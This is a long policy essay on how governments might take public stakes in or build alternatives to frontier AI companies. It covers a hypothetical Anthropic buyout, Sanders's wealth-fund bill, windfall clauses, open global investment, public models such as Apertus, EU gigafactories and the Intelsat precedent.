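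Beijing rarely needs to take over AI companies because it can direct them through the registration of models, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, government contracts and access to computing power. The Cairo Review calls this state steering, and points out that a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. China also depends on skilled engineers who want interesting work and good pay. If a takeover drove them away or slowed them down with paperwork, the laboratory could fall behind.

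Legal power is the easiest requirement for China to meet, but keeping staff may be as hard there as in the United States. Chinese researchers may find it harder to leave for a foreign rival, but those who stay can still do much less than their best work.

### The same buyout at three dates

Suppose Congress has voted to buy all of Anthropic's shares at the market price, against the founders' wishes, and to give them to a public corporation. Winning that vote may well be the hardest part in practice, but assuming it has passed lets us see which of the other requirements fails.

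#### Late 2026

The law would probably stand, since Congress had passed it and was paying full compensation. Shareholders could sue for more money, but this would not normally stop the transfer. The government could borrow the $1.1 trillion and take over Anthropic's contracts for computing power. Some weights might leak, though they would lose much of their value as newer models appeared.

In a public buyout of Anthropic, staff retention would fail first. Anthropic's employees do work that its AI systems can't yet do alone, and many of them own shares. A buyout at the market price would pay them for those shares and remove one of their main reasons to stay, while OpenAI and Google would be eager to hire them. The public corporation could offer large bonuses for staying, as private buyers often do, and some employees might prefer to work for the public. But if the best few hundred left together,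 the company's models might be second-rate within a year.

#### After the company has automated most of its own work

If AI systems did most of Anthropic's research, engineering and administration, resignations would matter much less, because most of the know-how would come with the weights.

Price would probably be the first obstacle to a government buyout of Anthropic. If automation made the company ten times as valuable, its shares would cost about $11 trillion, or more than two years of federal revenue. If the government borrowed that amount at 4.5%, it would owe about $500 billion a year in interest. Anthropic's profits might cover the interest while it kept its lead, but if a rival built a better system, taxpayers would be left with the debt. Congress could reduce the risk by buying 51% of the votes and shares, or by paying in stages as Saudi Arabia did.

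The price might stay manageable if several rivals had also automated, because competition would limit Anthropic's profits. The weights would then be the weakest point. Someone who stole Anthropic's weights in 2026 would still lack its researchers, but after automation the weights would provide most of what the thief needed. With enough rented chips abroad, the thief could recreate much of the company.

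#### After the state depends on the company's systems

Finally, suppose that the tax office, the courts and the army run on Claude, and that the people who used to do the work have left. The state would still have the law on its side. If the founders cooperated, the purchase could be uneventful.

Without the founders' cooperation, officials would first lose the ability to force a change by taking physical control of the data centres. At the earlier dates, they could enter the buildings and threaten to shut everything down until the founders handed over the passwords. Now a shutdown would also stop tax collection and military communications, so the founders might not believe the threat. Officials could also hardly plan the takeover in secret if Claude wrote their memos and checked their legal drafts.

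The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude even though OpenAI, Google and xAI were all willing to replace it. A state with only one supplier would have nobody to switch to. A government could preserve its leverage by keeping a second supplier in regular use, or by requiring the company in advance to maintain critical services during a dispute, as Kalash recommends for companies that receive public support. Both measures cost money for years before anyone needs them, and a government that trusts its supplier may decide not to pay for them.

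## Public stakes, wealth funds and wide shareholding

Buying all of Anthropic would cost about $1.1 trillion at its public offering price. Politicians, companies and researchers have proposed cheaper ways to give the public a share in AI, from a tax that companies would pay in stock to a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Only some of these would give the public votes as well as money.

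| Proposal | Size | Votes | Source of the shares or money | Use of the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | 50% of each large AI company | Half of the votes in each class of shares | New shares, which each company must issue as a tax | Payments to the American people, health care, education, housing |
| Altman's proposal (reported July 2026) | 5% of each leading US AI company | Not settled | Shares given by the companies | Payments to the public |
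| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Left open | Left open | For governments and companies to agree | Payments to citizens |
| Windfall clause (2020) | A rising share of profits above a very high threshold | None | The company's profits | Projects that benefit humanity |
| Open global investment (2025) | Whatever people, funds and states buy, perhaps up to 20% for any one country | Depends on the class of shares | Purchases from the company or other shareholders | Shareholders keep them |

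### Half of every large AI company

A bill before the US Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, proposes the largest public stake. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in June 2026. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so a shareholder with 10% would then own 5%.

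Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and the fund would own half of that business only. The bill also forbids these companies from holding an AI company, so Amazon would apparently have to sell its $161 billion stake in Anthropic within those 90 days or move it into a separate AI company.

The fund would get half of each class of shares, and therefore half of the votes. It would receive non-voting shares to match Amazon's, and apparently a second special share to match the one that gives Anthropic's co-founders their majority. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. However, many small shareholders don't vote. If the other shareholders cast 80% of their votes, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or about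 56%.

A new seven-member commission would cast these votes and choose as many directors as the shares allowed, which would move a great deal of control to the public. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even when this reduced profits. For example, they could vote against releasing a dangerous model, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

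One clause bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete, which could get in the way of safety. If the commission used its votes to get OpenAI and Anthropic both to delay their next models by six months, a court might decide that this broke the rule. Yet a large shareholder in both companies would be unusually well placed to arrange such a delay.

#### Who would control the commission

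The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. These safeguards are weaker than they look, because one party could control every list if it held both houses, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several agencies with similar protection while they challenged their dismissals in court.

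Opponents of state shareholding fear that politicians would misuse the voting rights attached to the shares. A coalition of advocacy groups, quoted in the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, warned that governments could use ownership to pursue "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas in the marketplace". For instance, a president might press the commission to make AI companies train their models to favour his party.

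But presidents can put pressure on companies without owning any shares. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly in November 2026 before it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* reports that Huang denied Trump had pressured the board. Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, so the public could detect misuse of those votes more easily than a private phone call. Votes are also harder for a board to ignore than a call, so the fund would still add to the government's power.

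### A tax paid in stock

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* points out that companies or their shareholders could challenge the bill under the Constitution. If a court ruled that the transfer was a taking, the government might owe the owners the full market value of what it took. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, which is more than the federal government collects in a year.

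The government would answer that this is a tax, and courts very rarely treat taxes as takings. Opponents could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. New shares differ from raisins because the company gives up no assets, but the existing shareholders still lose half of their claim on the company. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide some taxes on property among the states by population, which may be why the bill describes its tax as a tax on AI activity. The outcome is hard to predict. A tax paid in money, which the fund then used to buy shares, would probably be easier to defend in court.

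The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation. The tax could also deter investment. A one-off tax on existing shares can't undo past investments, but it might make investors fear another tax. The bill's rule for later share sales would deter investment more, because the company would have to give the fund one free share for each share it sold.

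For example, suppose the fund and private investors each own half of a company worth $1 trillion. The company sells new shares for $100 billion, which makes it worth $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, now worth $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion. That leaves $450 billion for the earlier private investors, who started with $500 billion. In effect, half of the money raised has gone to the fund at the earlier investors' expense. The same rule applies to shares that employees receive as pay. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow or spend their earnings rather than issue shares, which is much easier for a profitable company than for a young laboratory.

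A large public share of the profits does not always deter investment. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and they still drill there, partly because the state bears most of their costs through tax deductions and refunds. Sanders's fund would take half the gains without helping to pay for the data centres. If it bought its portion of each new share issue at the same price as other investors, the earlier investors would not lose the $50 billion.

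### What a fund would pay each person

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that an annual payout of 5% would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The calculation is:

- $7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year
- $350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

Most of this money would come from companies such as Nvidia and the AI businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, rather than from OpenAI and Anthropic. With OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, a half stake in each would together pay only about $173 a person.

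If the fund held 5% of the same companies instead of 50%, it would be worth $700 billion. At the same payout rate, everyone would get about $103 a year. Neither stake would pay enough to replace a salary. To pay everyone $1,000 a month, a fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion.

The payments would not be automatic either. The bill authorises them, but Congress would have to approve the money, and no payment could require the fund to sell shares. Most of the cash would therefore have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than the nearly $600 billion of AI-related investment projected for the United States in 2026 (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026), and it would leave the companies with far less to spend on chips.

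The commission could sell shares, but it would lose votes. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in a company that issued no new shares would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies' value fell. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If the share price halved, so would the fund's value and, in time, the payment to each person.

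### Oil funds in Alaska and Norway

Sanders and Altman both point to Alaska, which has saved part of its oil revenue in a permanent fund since 1976. The fund had over $89 billion and paid each eligible Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The 2022 payment was $3,284. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto because the payments, like any other spending, needed the legislature's approval. Payments from Sanders's fund would be vulnerable to similar cuts.

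Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion, as Sanders notes in his New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. It invests only abroad, spreads its money over thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year. The fund therefore shares income but has very little control over any company. The fund Sanders proposes would have much more control, but it would invest only in one industry, so a fall in AI shares would hurt it far more than Norway's.

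Alaska and Norway did not have to take their oil from private owners. Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies found the state's largest oil field, and Norway claimed its seabed in 1963, several years before the first major discovery there. Both could set terms before companies had much to lose. AI companies, by contrast, already have shareholders, who will defend their stakes.

Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, since companies trained their models on the writing, art and conversation of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying. This is a good reason to share the wealth, but it doesn't justify his particular terms. Many of those people live outside the United States and would get nothing from the fund. It also isn't a reason to set the public's share at half rather than 5% or 90%, since engineers and investors contributed as well. A government can tax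 a company whether or not the public supplied its raw material, so the case for a fund may be stronger if it rests on the danger of leaving so much wealth and power with a few owners.

### A small stake shares income but not control

OpenAI also wants the public to have a stake, but not one that would give the state much power. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas for the economy. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold stakes in AI companies and other long-term investments. That makes it closer to Norway's fund than to Sanders's.

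According to a later Financial Times report, Altman made a more definite offer, suggesting that OpenAI and its main American rivals each put 5% of their shares into a fund like Alaska's (described in Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at the time. A 5% annual payout from that stake alone would give each American about $6.

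A 5% stake would not give the government control of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, so the government could not elect one even if its shares carried ordinary votes. At Anthropic, the co-founders would still outvote the government on general matters through their special share. But a gift of shares avoids a legal fight over takings, and it would deter investment much less than a 50% tax.

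The government could raise about as much money by taxing these companies as by owning shares in them. It already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% stake gives it a claim on 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of the original profits, so raising the tax rate on these companies to 25% would bring in about as much in the long run. A 50% stake would be similar to a tax rate of about 60%. Shares have one financial advantage, since a company that reinvests everything may pay little tax while its shares rise in value. But the main difference is that shares give the government votes.

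#### Intel and US Steel

The US government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake it acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. The money all came from existing programmes, including $5.7 billion in grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder. But it has little formal control, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

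At US Steel, by contrast, the government obtained a "golden share", which gives it a veto over decisions such as closing plants but no claim on the profits. A government that wanted both income and some control over AI companies could ask for a small stake and a veto on a short list of decisions. For Altman's fund, the terms of such a veto would matter much more than whether the stake was 5% or 10%.

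#### Owner and regulator at once

A government with shares in AI companies could lose money by regulating them. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares such a government to a referee with a stake in the teams. If a safety agency delayed a $1 trillion company's new model and the company lost a tenth of its value, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion.

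This concern is reasonable but easy to exaggerate when the stake is small. The corporate tax already gives the government a larger interest in the companies' profits, and $5 billion is about a thousandth of the government's yearly revenue. Politicians' wish to take credit may be a stronger influence. According to Sen, Trump has claimed that the Intel deal earned the country $60 billion to $70 billion, and a president who makes such claims may not want the share price to fall. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) adds that a financial incentive to help the companies grow would fit Trump's existing preference for light regulation.

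A stake could also make a government more willing to rescue a failing company. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares the situation to that of the banks that governments considered too big to fail in 2008. Sanders's bill forbids the fund to use its own money to bail out AI companies, but a later Congress could still use other money. Voters who received $1,000 a year from the fund might even demand a bailout. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that senior House Democrats drafted a resolution against AI bailouts in October 2026, but such a resolution would not bind later Congresses.

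A public fund that held only today's leading AI companies would lose money if a newcomer overtook them, so the state would have a reason to protect those companies. Sanders's fund would give the state less reason to do this, because the fund would receive half of any newcomer that reached $200 million in AI sales.

### What Washington has done since June 2026

Congress has not acted on Sanders's proposal. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses. They could try to pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its rules might exclude the provisions on votes and directors. Trump could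 still veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

Public ownership may not be the Democrats' first priority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for laws on data centres, model safety, cybersecurity, workers, civil rights and national security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's proposal to require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and to give board seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. This would shift some control without transferring any shares, but three seats would not be a majority on most boards. Jayapal has not yet introduced the proposal as a bill.

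The Trump administration has gone further in practice, though mostly outside AI. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but the White House found that the fund would need Congress's approval, according to the Cato Institute. The administration has since made deals, one at a time, for stakes in 41 companies. Cato counts 15 deals as closed, four as partly closed and 22 as only announced. The government has used loans converted into shares, the Defense Production Act and a law that subsidises chip factories, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*.

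A Senate defence bill would give the Pentagon explicit authority until 2037 to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. The list does not include AI developers, so the bill would not settle whether the government may take a stake in OpenAI.

Trump said in October that he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but he ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies, according to Sen. When asked in November about a stake in Nvidia, he said he would have loved one but did not want to be sued.

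Officials have also discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children, instead of a wealth fund, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Individual accounts would be harder for a later government to take money from than a single fund, but their owners could eventually sell. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers built up large holdings. A fund that keeps the shares on everyone's behalf avoids this problem.

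### Promising a share of future windfalls

A company could also promise to share its profits without giving anyone shares. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The money would go to projects that benefit humanity as a whole.

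World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Under one possible schedule, a company would pay nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output ($120 billion), 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. If it earned $2.4 trillion in a year, far more than any company ever has, it would owe about $251 billion, or roughly $31 for each person on Earth.

A company might agree to such a promise because the expected cost is low. If its directors see a 1% chance of owing $251 billion in a given year, the promise costs about $2.5 billion a year on average, and it may win goodwill from governments and employees. Once the profits are close, however, the company has a strong incentive to escape the promise. It could move profits into another company, renegotiate, or use its new wealth to fight the claim in court.

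OpenAI's profit caps were a promise similar to a windfall clause, and the 2025 restructuring removed them. A windfall clause would therefore need an outside enforcer who would not gain from its removal. The clause would also leave control entirely with the company, since its beneficiaries would have no votes.

### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, proposes keeping AI companies private but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). He thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this, and he presents the model partly as a reason not to nationalise the companies.

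In one detailed version, a single American company leads AGI development. Foreign governments and their citizens may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government regulates the company and can stop it from releasing a dangerous product, but promises not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. The company puts some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Foreign governments might also hold digital keys, so that the American data centres would stop if too many of those governments withdrew consent.

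Wide ownership would not necessarily mean wide control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely held too, but his model does not guarantee this.

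#### Would shared ownership prevent conflict?

Bostrom's main argument is that familiar property rules lower the risk of conflict. Courts, investors and governments already know how shares work, whereas a new international body would have to invent its rules and might take years to set up. Rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. A rival state could also buy part of the leading project, which might make that state less eager to race against the project or sabotage it.

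The last step is the weakest. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects, because the United States might refuse to sell them the best systems even if they owned shares. In a serious conflict, the United States could also easily seize the shares. It confiscated the American business of the German drug company Bayer during the First World War and auctioned it in 1918, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Data centres abroad and shared keys would give foreign shareholders more protection, but the US government might see them as a threat to its own security. Shared ownership seems more likely to reduce ordinary rivalry than to survive a crisis.

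#### Who gets the shares

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer to the world than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American owned an equal part of an AI project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96.

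This comparison is a useful warning against equating a national government with the whole public, but it does not show that open investment is equal. It assumes that people would own AI shares in the same pattern as other shares, but Anthropic's co-founders, for example, hold far more of the company than individual investors could buy in its offering. A typical person worldwide owns few or no shares and would probably get little under either plan. Within the United States, where the richest 1% own more than half of all shares, an equal public stake would spread ownership far more widely than open investment would. Bostrom suggests that charities, governments and public funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, though someone would have to provide the money.

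People who buy at the market price pay for the profits that investors already expect. If Anthropic's value grew from $1.1 trillion to $2.2 trillion, someone who bought at the offering would double their money. An investor who bought when the company was worth $1 billion would have made several hundred times as much, even after later share issues diluted their stake. Critics object that open investment would therefore legitimise enormous rewards for founders and early investors, including those the critics believe made a catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI.

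In reply, Bostrom has argued that these people invested under the existing rules and governments should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. His model would still allow progressive taxes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%. This answers part of the objection by protecting investors from a sudden change in the rules, but it leaves open how much of the gains they deserve to keep.

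A public fund that buys its shares or receives them as gifts could fit easily into Bostrom's model, but Sanders's tax would probably break the promise against confiscation. If governments wrote that promise into treaties, as Bostrom would like, a later parliament could gain a large stake only by paying for it, persuading the owners to give it away or breaking the treaty. A country that wants to take a 50% stake in its AI companies through a tax would therefore have to do so before making the promise.

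## Publicly and internationally owned AI projects

A government can build its own AI system, alone or with other states, instead of taking over a private AI company. It then owes shareholders no compensation and does not need a company's staff to stay. But it has to compete with companies that started earlier and spend far more.

Supporters of public AI often reply that a public system does not have to be the best. Private control is less likely to become locked in if people who dislike it have an alternative.

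### What a public option has to be able to do

A weaker system can limit what the owner of a stronger one can demand. Suppose that a private AI system does work worth $100 million a year for a tax office. If the office has no alternative, the company can charge almost the full $100 million. If a public system could do work worth $70 million and cost $10 million to run, the office would net $60 million by using it instead, so the company could charge at most $40 million. If the public system fell behind until its work was worth only $20 million, the company could charge up to $90 million. A public system loses its usefulness gradually as it falls behind.

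A government that builds its own AI system makes the design choices itself. By contrast, regulation often arrives only after developers have made choices that are hard to undo, as Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet observe in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026).

For a public project to keep a second path open, it must be able to:

- do essential work, such as running a tax office, well enough that the state could switch
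- get enough chips to serve everyone who would switch
- train or retrain its own models
- keep running if private suppliers object
- keep its funding in years when nobody needs it

The cheapest way to start a public AI project is to download an open-weight model and run it on publicly owned chips. These models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, but a public agency using them would depend on the companies that publish them. The main publishers listed in a presentation by Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), are all companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. If these companies stopped releasing open-weight models, an agency that could not train its own would fall further behind every month.

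### Switzerland trains its own model

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released a model called Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The larger version has 70 billion weights, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*. Training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the standard formula of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier.

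EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing power used for Apertus and related models at more than 10 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Renting that much would cost about $30 million at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. The team published the training data and code as well as the weights, so another public body with enough chips could check or repeat the training.

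Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also understand images and audio. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, and journalists in Basel use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS, 2026). Ibrahim (2026) reports more than four million downloads but also weaknesses on key tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with private frontier models.

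Apertus is already a real public option for Ticino's translators, but it is much less likely to replace Claude or ChatGPT for long programming tasks. It could also serve only a few people at once. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced 115,000 chip-hours for serving the model to the public, enough to run only about 13 chips for a year.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has much larger plans, but construction has not started. In July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training and running AI. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a minimum of 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, more than 50 times as many as the supercomputer that trained Apertus.

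The EU hopes for €30 billion of investment, of which up to €10 billion would be public. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), EU funding can reach €500 million for each smaller site and €1 billion for each larger one, or €5 billion in total, and national governments would match it. But only the first phase has firm EU funding:

4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

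The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which its members have not yet agreed.

The gigafactories would also be less public than the plan suggests, because the EU and 18 member states would be large customers rather than owners, buying computing time from the consortia that build them. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes one consortium of telecoms, cloud and energy companies. Spain's government has joined another with a bank and several companies. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid to catch up*, adds that the chips would still be American.

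After receiving no bids for the EU's AI gigafactories by October, the organisers moved the original deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). They did this to give bidders for the larger sites more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The deadline for the smaller sites is now 4 February 2027, because some governments need more time to approve the money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The Dutch government has said that its budget has no room for the plan, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*.

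Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, told ECO (*Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026) that she hoped the projects could start within a year. She said the first call for interest drew 77 proposals, when the Commission had expected four or five. But experts quoted in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* doubt that many European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules require an equal split between training and running models, while the experts estimate that training makes up only about 30% of demand.

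Weak demand for training is a problem for investors, but it could help public AI projects by leaving chips unused. Projects such as OpenEuroLLM, which develops open models for European languages, could use those chips if governments paid for them.

### Public computing in the United States and India

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). It has supported more than 800 research projects (NSF). In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for coordination and support, but not new chips (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*).

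Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If this refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals the theoretical maximum of about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips. Private companies donate part of the capacity, including Voltage Park, which promised a million chip-hours (NSF), enough to run about 114 chips for a year. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are also partners. NAIRR can help universities train experts whom a public project could later hire, but it is a poor fallback in a dispute with the companies that support it.

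California's CalCompute has no computing power yet. State law calls for a publicly owned cloud platform, within the University of California if possible, but the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to the campaign site California Compute. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires a consortium to report on costs, funding and governance by 1 January 2027. The consortium was still preparing its assessment a month before that deadline (StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026).

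India has spent more but owns less of what it pays for. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. By late 2025 the mission offered subsidised access to more than 38,000 chips, mostly in the data centres of private cloud companies. It also supports private developers such as Sarvam AI, which it chose in 2025 to build an Indian language model. Kalash mentions reports that the government might take a small stake in Sarvam in return.

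### Compared with one company

Anthropic's commitments for computing and other purchases over 12 months total $69.8 billion, or about $8 million an hour. NAIRR's new centre receives less than that hourly amount in a year.

| Project | Money | Computing power | Time Anthropic would take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus and related models | About $30 million in computing time | 10 million chip-hours | 4 hours |
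| EU gigafactories, firm EU money | €1 billion | None yet | 6 days |
| EU gigafactories, all planned public money | €10 billion over several years | At least 600,000 chips planned | 2 months |
| NAIRR's operations centre | $7 million a year | About 3.77 exaFLOPS across NAIRR, partly donated | Under an hour |
| CalCompute | None yet | None yet | – |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $250 million a year | More than 38,000 chips | 31 hours |

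This comparison makes the public projects look weaker than they are, because Anthropic also has to serve its customers and explore methods that may fail. A public laboratory could copy methods others have proved, and it would save money by staying a little behind, because AI of a given quality quickly becomes cheaper to run. But none of these projects has the money or chips to take over a large part of a government's work soon.

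A rich country could afford a more serious attempt. A US public laboratory with a budget of $10 billion a year would cost about 0.2% of federal revenue. Assuming a 5% chance each year of a dispute with private suppliers, the laboratory would be worth its cost if it saved more than $200 billion per dispute. It is uncertain whether Congress would keep funding it for decades, especially if AI companies lobbied against it.

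In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls for governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a shared research centre with access to frontier-scale computing. He accepts that it would not match the largest private budgets but thinks that limited resources could lead it to methods the companies overlook. He compares it to the early internet, whose open protocols let anyone build on it without permission. The comparison is a better argument for publishing research than for expecting a public laboratory to keep up, because the laboratory would need expensive chips, whereas copying a protocol costs almost nothing.

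### How Intelsat shared out satellites

Several countries can also own a system together. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how it worked. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the earnings and free access to technical information. Private companies built the satellites under contract, and COMSAT, a private company created by the US government, managed the system.

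Votes depended on how much each member used the system. There was no satellite traffic to measure in 1964, so the founders used estimates based on international telephone calls. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, however many countries joined.

The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not make the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them if the other three countries supported them.

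The founders had promised to renegotiate, and permanent agreements took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and by 1979 Intelsat had taken over its own management from COMSAT. Investment shares continued to follow use, so ownership could change regularly without a new treaty. If a country's share of the traffic rose from 2% to 4%, it paid for a larger part of Intelsat, and members whose share had fallen got money back.

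The United States agreed to a smaller role later because it wanted to control the early choices and expected its technological lead to shrink. It used that control to choose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. The telephone company AT&T had planned satellites in lower orbits that would mainly have served rich countries, so the ownership of the system affected which technology was adopted.

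Intelsat later lost business to national and regional satellites and then to undersea cables. Its rules required it to charge all countries the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to win poor countries over. Rich members stopped supporting public ownership, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its 37-year history shows that states can share a valuable technology for a long time, but that they may stop when the most powerful members lose interest.

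### An Intelsat for AGI

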